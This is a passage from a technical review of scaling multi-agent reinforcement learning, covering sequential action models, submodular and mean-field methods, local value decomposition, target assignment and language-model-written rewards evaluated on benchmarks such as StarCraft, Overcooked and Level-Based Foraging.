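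The Multi-Agent Transformer, from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), also chooses actions in order after training. It reads all the agents' observations, then outputs one action at a time, using the earlier actions as input. It did better than MAPPO and HAPPO on three benchmarks. A later model, Sable, replaces the transformer's attention with retention, which keeps a running summary. *Oryx* (2025), which adapts Sable to learn from recorded data, reports that its computation while acting grows linearly with the number of agents and doesn't grow with episode length.

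### Does choosing in order avoid the exponential growth?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) repeats a common argument for sequential choice, that it makes the search grow additively with the number of agents instead of multiplicatively. This is true of the options the team examines when it acts, which number n × a. It isn't true of what the model has to know, because the right choice for each agent can depend on all the choices before it. For ten robots with five actions each, a table covering every choice in every context would need

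5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030

entries, which is more than the 9,765,625 in a plain table of joint actions. A neural network can manage with far fewer numbers if similar contexts call for similar choices. In the needle game they don't, and the first nine robots get no hint of whether they are on the right track.

Generalisation varies with the model and the task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Sable-based models on recordings from many tasks. Larger models did better on both training and test tasks, up to a size limit that was higher for Robotic Warehouse than for three easier benchmarks.

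When agents choose greedily one after another, they can also miss the team optimum. In Son and colleagues' table, suppose both agents currently choose at random, which gives an average reward of −4.44. The first agent picks B because its advantage is 0.44, compared with −0.89 for A. The second agent's best reply is then B or C, and the team gets 0. If the first agent had picked A, the second could have replied with A for an advantage of 13.33, and the team would have got 8.

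The first agent needs to judge A by the reward the team gets when the second agent responds well. A sequence model can learn this because the second agent sees the first one's choice, but the first agent must keep trying A until the second has learned the right response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the order in which agents choose a key modelling choice, because early agents influence later ones.

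### A guarantee for rewards with diminishing returns

Having agents choose greedily in order does have a guarantee when the team reward is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. For example, if drones earn a point for each distinct object in view, an extra drone adds only the objects that the others can't see. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) proves that planning for one agent at a time earns at least about half the best possible return.

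1. The first drone plans a route that maximises the reward it would earn alone.
2. The algorithm simulates many episodes of that route.
3. The second drone plans a route that adds as much as possible to the reward in those episodes, and the algorithm simulates that route too.
4. The remaining drones do the same in turn.

Each drone in effect plans with a difference reward that counts only the drones before it. With high probability, the resulting return V satisfies

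V ≥ V*/2 − εnH,

where V* is the best return of any joint policy, H is the number of steps, the reward per step is at most 1, and ε depends on the number of simulated episodes. To keep the error term at a tenth of the maximum return for twenty drones, ε must be 0.005. This takes 20,000 simulated episodes per drone, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The total work grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

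The shortfall can be close to half. Suppose drone 1 can watch either a harbour with 10 ships or a car park with 9 cars, and drone 2 can reach only the harbour. If drone 1 plans first, it takes the harbour, drone 2 adds nothing, and the team sees 10 objects. If drone 2 plans first, drone 1 takes the car park and the team sees all 19. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when the task lasts one step.

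The proof also assumes that adding an agent never lowers the reward, that no agent affects how another moves, and that the algorithm can compute the reward for any subset of the team. Warehouse robots that block each other's aisles violate the second assumption. The algorithm also requires a model of how each agent's actions change that agent's state. A second algorithm learns this model from experience, and its average shortfall from half the optimum shrinks towards zero over many episodes.

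A crate that needs three robots violates diminishing returns, because the reward comes only when the third robot arrives. If the robots plan one at a time, the first gains nothing by going to the crate, so it doesn't go, and the same is true of each robot after it.

### Do these methods beat MAPPO and IPPO?

Simpler methods often do about as well. *MARLlib* (2022) lists two scores for each method on several StarCraft battles, both in reward per episode.

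| Team | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 20.24, 20.18 | 20.25, 20.21 | 18.04, 16.30 | 19.01, 17.25 |
| 3 units | 19.36, 7.95 | 18.17, 17.24 | 19.03, 18.55 | 16.04, 19.84 |
| 8 units | 13.36, 14.30 | 19.91, 19.52 | 19.57, 19.38 | 19.66, 19.32 |
| 10 units | 11.37, 10.37 | 17.78, 16.86 | 18.49, 19.31 | 18.40, 18.34 |

MAPPO did best with two units, about as well as VDN and QMIX with eight, and slightly worse than them with ten. IPPO did much worse than the other three with eight and ten units. But in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, IPPO and MAPPO both scored about −66, far better than the −190 that VDN and QMIX scored. MAPPO and QMIX did about equally well in the 2025 MATE tests with three marines.

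All these methods learn from a reward that someone has to supply. QMIX's StarCraft results relied on the benchmark's default reward, which gives points for damage and kills as well as for winning.

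## Can a large population be treated as an average or as local groups?

A large team is much easier to handle if its agents are interchangeable or if each one affects only a few others, because either structure can remove the exponential growth in joint actions. The reward for interchangeable agents depends on how many take each action, not on which ones, while an agent with only local influence has a value that depends mainly on its neighbours. But averages mislead when a single agent or an exact number matters, and local methods lose their advantage when every agent affects all the others.

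### Counting agents instead of listing them

One hundred warehouse robots with five actions each have 5^100, or about 7.9 × 10^69, joint actions. If only the number of robots taking each action matters, these reduce to

C(n + a − 1, a − 1) = C(104, 4) = 4,598,126

different cases. To see why, draw the robots as 100 dots in a row and add four bars to separate the five actions. The row has 104 positions, and choosing four of them for the bars fixes all five counts. With a fixed number of actions, the number of cases grows only polynomially, like n^(a−1).

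| Robots (n) | Joint actions (5^n) | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 100 | about 7.9 × 10^69 | 4,598,126 |
| 1,000 | about 10^699 | about 4.2 × 10^10 |

In the lifting game, a hundred robots that explore independently all choose A about once in 10^30 tries. But with two actions, the number of robots choosing A can take only 101 values, so a controller that sets this number can find the 10 points within 101 trials.

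The saving shrinks when the robots differ. With two types of 50 robots each, the controller has to count each type separately, which gives C(54, 4)², or about 10^11, cases. If every robot is its own type, the number is 5^100 again. The number also grows if location matters. If each robot can be in any of ten places, there are 50 combinations of place and action, and 100 robots can spread over them in about 7 × 10^39 ways. Counting every case is then impractical, so methods used in practice rely on approximations.

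### Responding to the average

Mean-field methods borrow an idea from physics, where researchers replace the pull of countless particles on one another with the average pull on a single particle. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Q-learning. Each agent's value function takes its own action and the average action of its neighbours:

Qᵢ(s, **u**) ≈ Qᵢ(s, uᵢ, ū),

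where ū lists the fraction of neighbours taking each action.

The derivation starts by assuming that an agent's value is the average of its values for pairing up with each neighbour. If 30% of the neighbours turn left and 70% turn right, that average is 0.3 times the value of meeting a left-turner plus 0.7 times the value of meeting a right-turner, so it depends only on the fractions. The derivation therefore relies on each neighbour affecting the agent separately and all neighbours affecting it in the same way.

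Each agent's best action depends on the average action, which depends on everyone's actions. Yang and colleagues handle this circular dependence by having each agent respond to the previous average, then recomputing the average from the new actions. They prove that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, under strong assumptions about every one-step game that arises during training.

They tested the method on a task called the Gaussian squeeze, in which each agent picks a number from 0 to 9 and the team's reward depends on the sum x:

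x e^(−(x − 400)²/200²).

With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the mean-field methods still learned the task, while four alternatives failed completely. Yang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which they say reduces the noise from other agents' exploration.

Another possible explanation, based on the reward formula, is that the alternatives never found a useful reward, regardless of the noise. The reward is highest when the agents' choices add up to about 445. When 100 agents choose at random, their sum averages 450, which earns about 98% of the maximum reward before any learning. When 500 agents choose at random, their sum is about 2,250, and the reward is about 10^−34.

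In a battle between two armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning. But the mean-field version of a policy-gradient method did worse than independent Q-learning, so using the average didn't guarantee an advantage.

### One reward for any number of agents

Mean-field control applies the same idea to a whole team that follows a common policy. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, give every agent a reward of the form

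r(x, μ, u, ν),

where x and u are the agent's own state and action, and μ and ν are the distributions of states and actions across the population. The team maximises the average of these rewards.

This lets the designer write the reward once. For example, a warehouse robot could earn 1 for each delivery and lose 2 times the fraction of robots in its aisle. The formula is the same for ten robots or ten thousand, and the designer never has to consider individual joint actions.

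However, the agents have to pursue the average reward, not just their own. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mean-field control, which seeks the common policy with the lowest expected cost to the population, from mean-field games, in which each agent takes the population's behavior as given and responds to it. Suppose a long route always takes 10 minutes, and a short one takes 10 minutes times the fraction of robots using it. In the game, every robot takes the short route because it is never slower, and they all need 10 minutes. Under mean-field control, half the robots take each route, and the average is 7.5 minutes.

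Even when a reward is written in terms of fractions, team size can still affect what the robots learn. The lifting game's reward depends only on the fractions of robots choosing A and B. But when each robot starts out equally likely to choose either, a team of seven learns to earn the 10 points and a team of eight doesn't. This happens because the reward jumps from almost nothing to 10 when the last robot joins the others.

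### How accurate is the average?

For smooth rewards, the mean-field error typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. If each robot independently takes the north aisle with probability 0.5, the fraction that does so has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 robots and 0.5 points with 10,000. Gu and colleagues prove that the return of a common policy in the real team differs from its mean-field value by at most C/√n, where C doesn't depend on n. The complexity of their learning algorithm doesn't depend on n either, though it grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a traffic congestion problem, the algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods with more than about 50 agents.

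The proof requires identical agents, and rewards, movements and policies that change smoothly with the population. It also requires

γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1,

where L_P measures how strongly the population affects an agent's movements and L_Π how strongly policies react to the population. Random deviations from the average can grow at every step, and this condition makes discounting shrink them faster than they grow. It is very strict when the future matters. With γ = 0.99, L_P has to be below about 0.005 even if the policies ignore the population. Moving a tenth of the robots to another aisle could then change a robot's chance of getting through by at most 0.05 percentage points. The approximation may still work when the condition fails, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

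Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that treating a large population as an average can fail badly in competitive games. In their worst case, a player has a large incentive to deviate from the mean-field solution unless the number of players is at least on the order of 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 30 steps, that is about a billion players. The result doesn't directly apply to teams, but it shows that a population of thousands isn't necessarily large enough for the approximation to work.

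### Learning from a sample of agents

Mean-field tables still grow with the population, because a larger population can be distributed in more ways. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) avoids this by learning from a sample of the agents. In its model, a global agent, such as a dispatcher, guides n local agents.

1. The method picks k of the local agents, ignores the others, and learns a good policy for this smaller team.
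2. When the full team acts, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at every step and chooses its action as if they were the whole team.
3. Each local agent does the same with itself and k − 1 randomly chosen others.

The shortfall from the optimal return is on the order of 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't grow with the number of agents, n. Halving the shortfall takes a sample four times as large.

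The guarantee is loose at practical sample sizes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, ten states and five actions per agent, five actions for the global agent, and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall exceeds the highest possible return until the sample size k reaches about 2,900 in a very large population. However, policies improved steadily as k increased in Anand and colleagues' experiments.

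The model also leaves out most teamwork. The reward is the global agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards, and a local agent's movements depend only on itself and the global agent, so two robots can't earn anything by lifting a crate together. A follow-up, *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026), aims for an approximate equilibrium instead of the optimum. In the example with ten states and five actions, the global agent's table grows like k^10 instead of k^50.

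### What an average leaves out

Suppose the team earns a reward only if exactly half the robots take each of two aisles. If every robot flips a coin, the mean-field model predicts a perfect split, but 100 robots split exactly evenly only about 8% of the time, and 10,000 robots about 0.8% of the time. As the team grows, the fraction in each aisle tends to get closer to one half, but an exact match becomes less likely. As with the drones that had to climb, fixed roles solve the problem, here by assigning half the robots to each aisle in advance.

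A similar problem arises when the outcome depends on a single agent. Suppose one of 100 robots has to hold a door open. A mean-field model can treat the door as held when 1% of the population is assigned to it. But if each robot independently goes to the door with probability 0.01, no robot is there 37% of the time. Raising the chance of success to 99% requires each robot to go with probability of about 0.045, which sends four or five robots to the door on average, although only one is needed.

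If only one particular robot has the key, its position matters far more than its 1% weight in the average. The designer can make that robot a separate type, or make it the global agent in Anand and colleagues' model. Their method can handle a number of types that grows slowly with the population, but not a team in which every robot has a different job.

### Influence that fades with distance

Local methods let agents differ but assume that each agent directly affects only its neighbours in a network. In 2020, Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman, Na Li and colleagues used this assumption to develop methods that, according to Anand and colleagues, search only over policies based on a truncated part of the network.

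Discounting is one reason truncation can work. Suppose each agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours, and its reward and policy depend only on its own situation. A change then spreads by at most one link per step, so a change more than κ links away can't affect an agent's reward for at least κ + 1 steps. By then, discounting has multiplied the reward by γ^(κ+1). A truncated value function therefore includes only the states and actions of agents within κ links. If rewards are never negative, the omitted states and actions can change the agent's return by at most γ^(κ+1) times the highest possible return.

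With γ = 0.9, it takes 21 links to bring this below 10%. Influence often also weakens with each link, and if each one passes on at most half of the effect, two links are enough. For robots in a line, each truncated value function then covers five robots and 3,125 joint actions, however long the line is. On a square grid, two links cover 13 robots and about 1.2 billion joint actions. If every robot is linked to every other, one link covers the whole team, so truncation doesn't reduce the number of joint actions. Gu et al. and Anand et al. both point out this weakness in dense networks.

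### Local rewards without selfish agents

Local rewards reduce the noise that other agents' actions add to each agent's reward, but they can lead agents to raise their own rewards at the group's expense. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) combines local rewards with value decomposition in a method called LOMAQ.

1. Each agent's network scores its own actions, as in QMIX.
2. The designer divides the agents into groups, which can be as small as one agent. Each group has its own QMIX-style mixing network, which combines the scores of its members and their neighbours.
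3. Each mixing network learns to predict the future rewards of its own group.

Each agent's score contributes to its own and its neighbours' predictions, so the agent learns to consider its neighbours' rewards. If the true values fit this structure, the agents' individual choices together maximise the team's value.

Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ with 15 agents on two tasks. In one, the agents balanced poles on carts joined by springs, and in the other they covered landmarks while staying within limited regions. LOMAQ learned faster and performed better than every alternative tested. Independent learners with local rewards also learned quickly, but they reached a worse result because each optimized only its own reward.

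When the environment supplies only a team reward, LOMAQ can learn to split it into local rewards. If the split allows only a separate reward for each agent, the total can be wrong. For example, two agents standing on the same landmark should earn the team 1 point, but their learned rewards added up to 2. Allowing a reward for the pair corrected this. In the earlier expansion, each agent alone has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1, which gives the correct total of 1. The designer has to know the network in advance, and the number of possible group terms grows exponentially with the size of a neighbourhood.

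### Assigning targets to trained individuals

Some teams need to coordinate only on who does what. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study identical agents that have to reach a set of targets without affecting one another's movements. Let j(s, z) be the expected cost for a single agent in state s to reach target z. They prove that the team's lowest expected cost is at most

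min Σ j(sᵢ, z_σ(i)),

averaged over the agents, where the minimum runs over all ways σ of assigning one target to each agent.

Suppose vehicle 1 is 4 minutes from customer A and 5 from customer B, while vehicle 2 is 5 minutes from A and 12 from B. Sending vehicle 1 to A, its nearest customer, leaves B for vehicle 2 and gives a total of 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. The best assignment sends vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A, for a total of 5 + 5 = 10 minutes. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match twenty vehicles to twenty customers, but a standard algorithm finds the best one in steps that grow only with the cube of the number of vehicles.

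The bound is exact when nothing is random. Otherwise the team may do better by reassigning targets after a lucky or unlucky step. The resulting method, SALT, trains one policy that takes a target as an input, estimates j from the same experience, and uses the estimates to assign targets. It can repeat the assignment at every step.

In a grid world with seven agents and random disturbances, SALT cut average travel times by 23–61% compared with six other methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and mean-field Q-learning. Pezzetti and colleagues then trained teams of 2 to 128 agents, enlarging the grid to keep the density of targets roughly constant. SALT learned to reach 99% of the targets even with 128 agents, while MAPPO failed to reach 70% with just eight agents within two billion interactions with the environment.

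The paper attributes the gap between SALT and MAPPO to MAPPO's exponentially growing joint state-action space. But MAPPO doesn't have to list the joint actions, and it has to learn from scratch which agent should go where, while SALT has an exact algorithm for this. The experiment shows that knowing the task's structure helps enormously, but not that the number of joint actions caused the gap.

Pezzetti and colleagues also trained SALT with 20 delivery vehicles on a map of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, then used the same policy for fleets of 1 to 100. The policy cut the median travel time by 14.8% for one vehicle and 21.3% for 100, compared with a rule that assigns vehicles once and sends them along the shortest paths. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so much of the gain must come from better routing around traffic lights and congestion. The theory doesn't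 cover collisions or strong interactions between vehicles.

### A shared price for a shared limit

Agents that don't affect one another's movements may still have to share a limited resource. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, consider buildings with batteries and solar panels that try to keep their electricity bills low while their total use of the grid stays below a limit. Their method assumes that each building acts on its own state, that no building's actions change another's state, and that the rewards and grid use simply add up. It puts an internal price λ on grid use, so that each building maximises

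(own reward) − λ × (own grid use).

1. In training, a single building learns a policy that takes λ as an input and practises with many different values.
2. In use, each building keeps its own copy of λ, raising it when its grid use exceeds an equal share of the limit and lowering it otherwise.
3. At every step, each building moves its λ slightly towards the average of its neighbours' values.

The third step, averaging, is essential. In the main test, two of the seven buildings had twice the demand of the others. Without averaging, their prices rose to the maximum, and the buildings stayed under the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With averaging, they stayed under the limit and met the demand.

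Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also compared the method with a central controller that set one price using perfect information. The cost differed by less than 0.2%. This is a weak test of the averaging, because grid use was almost identical even though the method's price averaged 1.49, against 2.11 for the controller. The policies seem to respond little to price in that range.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained two policies, one for each type of building, in 26.7 minutes, then ran copies of them in groups of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000. Computing time grew linearly with group size, and the prices converged at every size. The comparison with the central controller used only seven buildings, so we don't know how close the larger groups came to the lowest possible cost.

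### Many agents in training or many copies in use

A large number of agents can describe very different achievements.

| Test | Agents in training | Agents in use | What connects the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian squeeze | 100 to 1,000 | same | The sum of their choices |
| LOMAQ | 15 | 15 | Neighbours' movements or landmarks |
| SALT, grid world | 2 to 128 | same | Who takes which target |
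| SALT, Manhattan | 20 | 1 to 100 | Who takes which target |
| Building energy | One at a time | 7 to 1,000 | A shared limit |

Descent-Guided Policy Gradient trained up to 1,500 agents together, so it had to handle cross-agent noise during training. The building policies had no such noise because each building trained alone. Copying a trained policy takes much less computation when the task allows it, but the copies can handle only the interactions that their inputs describe. For example, a building can respond to its neighbours through the price, but a warehouse robot trained alone in an empty aisle has not practised getting past another robot coming the other way.

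## Can language models write the rewards?

Language models can write rewards that train small teams far better than some standard hand-written ones. The models' advantage is their knowledge of the task, much of which comes from reading the simulator's code. Their rewards don't shrink the joint action space, and finding a good one still takes many training runs. The largest team trained on such a reward appears to be 30 simulated robots.

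### The argument for objectives in words

Su and colleagues argue that hand-designed rewards are becoming obsolete. An engineer who wants robots to collaborate efficiently must express this goal as a weighted sum of terms, such as completed tasks minus collisions, which loses much of the meaning. A language model could instead turn a written request into reward code. The same request to avoid collisions and keep throughput high would work for 2 robots or 20. The model could also revise the reward when the robots misbehave, and people could check a sentence more easily than a list of weights.

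Their premise that large joint action spaces make rewards nearly impossible to shape holds only for some rewards. Their evidence comes mostly from outside multi-agent learning, including work on single robots and on training language models to solve problems with checkable answers. They acknowledge that demonstrations with teams typically involve 2 to 10 agents.

Su and colleagues separate two uses of language models. In one, the model writes a reward and the agents learn from it with ordinary methods such as MAPPO. In the other, language models control the agents and coordinate by exchanging messages. Only the first involves writing rewards. Its agents still learn from numerical rewards, so cross-agent noise and inferior equilibria can trap them as before if the new reward is no better than the old one.

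To test whether the approach scales, Su and colleagues propose training teams of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 agents on navigation, resource collection and formation control, using one fixed prompt to generate the rewards for every team size. They expect the engineering effort to stay constant with this prompt, whereas the effort of designing rewards by hand would grow at least in proportion to the number of agents. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

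The prediction about hand-made rewards is doubtful. The built-in reward in the combat game SMAX is given for reducing enemy health, and its formula is the same for five units or fifty. The lines of code and tunable weights that the proposal suggests counting would therefore not increase. It would be more useful to test whether a fixed reward still trains a good team as the team grows, as one recent experiment begins to do.

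### Write, train, read, revise

Most later work builds on a loop from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, or uses it as a baseline.

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It writes 16 candidate rewards as Python functions.
2. A standard learner trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A separate measure of success, such as whether a robot hand caught the object, scores each policy.
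4. A program summarises how the best candidate's success and individual reward terms changed during training.
5. The language model reads this summary and writes 16 revised candidates.

The model can learn more from the summary than from a score. For example, if one term never changes during training, the model can rescale or replace it. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and restarted the whole search five times, producing 400 candidate rewards per task. On 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. Each task used a single PPO learner, even when it involved two hands.

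The loop still needs a numerical objective, because somebody has to write the measure of success in step 3. But it supplies knowledge that a learner would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. For example, the code for a crate might specify that lifting it takes three robots. In the needle game, a language model could read the winning joint action in the code and write a function that rewards each robot for doing its part, which would save the team millions of trials. This works only if readable code or a good task description reveals the answer. Otherwise, the model has to search too.

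### Paying for worthless soup

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied what can go wrong with a reward for a team of two. In the kitchen game Overcooked, two chefs make onion soup. In its Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates them, so one has to pass onions and dishes to the other, who cooks. The team earns 20 for delivering a soup with three onions and nothing for any other soup.

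The game's built-in shaping adds 3 points for each ingredient put in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish that the team needs and 5 for collecting a cooked soup. These points go to whichever chef acts. After training with them, the chefs delivered 407 soups in 150 evaluation episodes. All 407 soups were invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

This is unsurprising, because the cook gets the same reward per onion from a one-onion soup as from a correct soup, which takes longer. If we leave dishes aside, a one-onion soup gives the cook 3 for the onion and 5 for the pickup, or 8 in total. A correct soup gives 9 for the three onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 for the cook's half of the delivery reward, or 24 in total, which is 8 per onion.

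Urgun and Gungor gave a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, measurements of such incentives. Their program replays a recorded moment in the game twice, once with a chef performing an action, such as picking up a soup, and once with both chefs staying put. The difference in that chef's reward shows whether the reward favours the action. If the difference is positive for collecting a worthless soup, the reward is faulty, and the model revises the terms responsible. It can test a revision in a short training run before a full one.

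The table below shows the search in Forced Coordination. The middle columns give the extra reward for each mistake, and each reward's return comes from one training run.

| Reward | Starting an incomplete soup | Picking up a worthless soup | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Shared credit for useful ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
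| Pickup incentive corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Supplier also credited for a correct soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

With penalties alone, the chefs stopped delivering bad soups but didn't deliver any good ones. The large improvement came when both chefs received credit for putting useful ingredients in the pot.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new policies on five fresh random seeds and compared the final reward with four alternatives. The manual reward uses the built-in points but shares them equally. One alternative follows the Eureka loop, and another gives the language model the same tools but no incentive measurements. The table also includes a second kitchen and a two-agent version of Level-Based Foraging, where the highest possible return is 1.

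| Reward | Forced Coordination | Second kitchen | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Manual shaping, shared | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model without measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The repaired reward had the highest average on every task, but its lead over manual shaping in Forced Coordination is uncertain (95% confidence interval for the difference: −8.8 to 50.3). On another set of five seeds, the same reward averaged only about 68. Doubling the training time narrowed its lead over the Eureka-style reward to 168.0 against 163.1. Each method had only one search per task, so luck in the search could account for some of the differences.

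The method also shifts some of the engineering from the rewards to the measurements. Urgun and Gungor designed these separately for each type of task, using their knowledge of which soups are worthless and which food both foragers can reach.

### The same points for a different chef

Urgun and Gungor got a much clearer result from another experiment in the same study, in which they changed only which chef received the points and kept every reward term and the team's total the same. With the manual reward, giving all the intermediate points to the acting chef cut the return from 65.6 to 0.4.

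They did the same with the ingredient points in the repaired reward. When the cook put a useful onion in the pot, the repaired reward gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5, while the altered version gave the cook all 6. The return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements from 13.8 per episode to 2.1. The supplier would still have earned 10 points from every correct delivery, but the chefs rarely got far enough to learn this.

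Two chefs with six actions each have only 36 joint actions, so the size of the joint action space can't explain the failure. The result does depend on each chef learning from its own reward. If the learner had added all the points into one team reward, it would have received the same signal from both versions. Difference rewards address the same problem with a fixed formula, while the language model found a useful way to divide credit through trial and revision.

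### From five and eight units to ten

Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, came closest to testing a fixed reward on a larger team. Urgun asked a language model to write one reward program for a whole family of tasks. For SMAX, the model could study and test rewards in three battles, with five, five and eight allied units. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new teams of ten from scratch.

The language model, again GPT-6.1 Sol, could read the simulator's code, inspect recorded battles and write its own programs to analyse them. It worked in three rounds of two separate sessions, each of which produced one candidate reward. A session could request up to two probes, which are complete training runs of about five million steps on a draft reward. A fixed rule then chose the candidate with the largest average improvement over the built-in reward in the three development battles.

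With one draft reward, a team of five marines won only 22 of 256 battles against six opposing marines. The language model examined recordings of the fights and found missed chances to fire. It removed penalties tied to each unit's survival, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attacking and evading. With the new draft, the team won 238 of 256 battles. The individual penalties may have encouraged marines to avoid fights their team needed them to join, but because the model changed several terms at once, it is impossible to tell how much each change helped.

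Urgun compared the final program with the built-in reward and with two simpler searches. One search received standard training reports instead of selecting its own evidence, and the other revised the best earlier reward in the style of Eureka. The table shows the percentage of battles won by teams of ten, averaged over ten training seeds.

| Reward | Ten marines against eleven | Ten mixed units against ten | Average | Model calls in search |
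|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 | none |
| Standard reports | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 | 18 |
| Eureka-style | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 | 155 |

Ten marines that each choose among eleven targets have 11^10, or about 26 billion, joint actions from targeting alone. Changing the reward raised the win rate from 27.3% to 96.1%, even though the number of joint actions, the learning algorithm and the training time stayed the same. Poor shaping must therefore have caused much of the original failure. The built-in reward also did far better in the other ten-unit battle, which is further evidence that team size wasn't the main obstacle.

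Most of the improvement against eleven marines came from replacing the built-in reward, since even the simplest search reached 87.6%. The case for GARDEN's more elaborate search is weaker, because that search used 155 model calls instead of 18 and Urgun ran each kind of search only once. The ten training seeds show how much results vary under a given reward, but not how much they would vary if the language model searched again. Urgun had also looked at one of the two ten-unit battles in pilot runs, so the test wasn't completely blind.

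A separate program for Overcooked raised returns by 58.2% and 52.5% in two new kitchens, compared with the built-in shaping. These results show that a reward can transfer to a new layout, but every team had two chefs, so they don't show whether it would work for larger teams.

### Changing the reward during training

A reward that helps agents early in training may be less useful later. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to adjust the reward as a team learns Level-Based Foraging. The models choose the strength and weights of six terms in a potential, such as progress towards food and how evenly the agents divide up the targets, but they can't write arbitrary code.

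1. One language model reads the training results and a summary of the agents' behaviour, and diagnoses what is going wrong.
2. A second model proposes new weights.
3. Starting from the current policies, each proposal gets a short training run, and so does a control that keeps the old weights.
4. A fixed rule adopts a proposal only if it beats the control.

In the hardest test, three agents had to collect four items of food on a 15 by 15 grid. With MAPPO, the best return during training rose from 0.75 with the sparse reward to 0.98. Weights chosen once with a single language model reached 0.85, and fixed weights chosen without a language model reached 0.84. QMIX barely learned with the sparse reward, and the better reward raised its best return only from 0.05 to 0.10.

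The adaptive method had an advantage in the comparison because it used more training steps. Its diagnostic run, trial runs and short tests add up to about 22 million steps in the MAPPO task, and the final team retains some of that training. Training on the sparse reward alone used 10 million steps. The gap might have been smaller if the simpler methods had also received the extra steps.

*Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* also adjusts a reward over several rounds.

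 That 2025 paper reports that robots reached a 100% success rate in evaluation sooner with the language model's reward than with a human-designed one.

### Thirty robots and sixteen traffic lights

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward for a team of 30 robots that arrange themselves into shapes such as letters. Each robot earns 1 if it is inside the shape, isn't colliding with a neighbour and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. A robot can meet these conditions by responding to its surroundings, so it doesn't have to wait for the other 29 to act correctly at the same moment.

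The language model also wrote a simple controller that pulls robots into the shape and pushes them apart from each other, and training encouraged the robots to imitate it. These robots covered 58.4% of the shape on average, about the same as a carefully hand-designed controller (58.2%) and slightly more than robots trained on a human-written reward (56.3%). But the robots with the human-written reward had no controller to imitate, so the difference may not come from the reward. Robots trained on the language model's reward without the controller still collided in the shapes L and T after 4,000 episodes. The full method also worked on eight real robots.

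The prompt also took some engineering and included guiding questions and ready-made functions for the task. With both, the language model produced correct code in 68.5% of 200 attempts, compared with 2.5% without the ready-made functions.

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) tested their new reward-search method and five older ones on a grid of 16 traffic lights, each with its own learner. Each light had eight possible actions, which gave 8^16, or about 281 trillion, joint actions, but all six methods ended at nearly the same level. The lights received feedback about delays at every step, which left little for a better search to improve. The new method's advantage was largest on a power grid with a single controller, where the score depended on avoiding a blackout for four weeks. Sparse feedback affected the search more than the number of joint actions did.

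### The cost of trying a reward

Calling a language model takes little time compared with testing whether the reward it writes works. In the traffic grid, training and testing one candidate took 61 minutes on average, so a search through 128 candidates needs about 130 hours, although several can run at once. Some methods discard bad candidates earlier. *From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (2026), which designs rewards for teams of drones, checks the code and logic of three candidates per round, then trains a separate set of policies for each one that passes.

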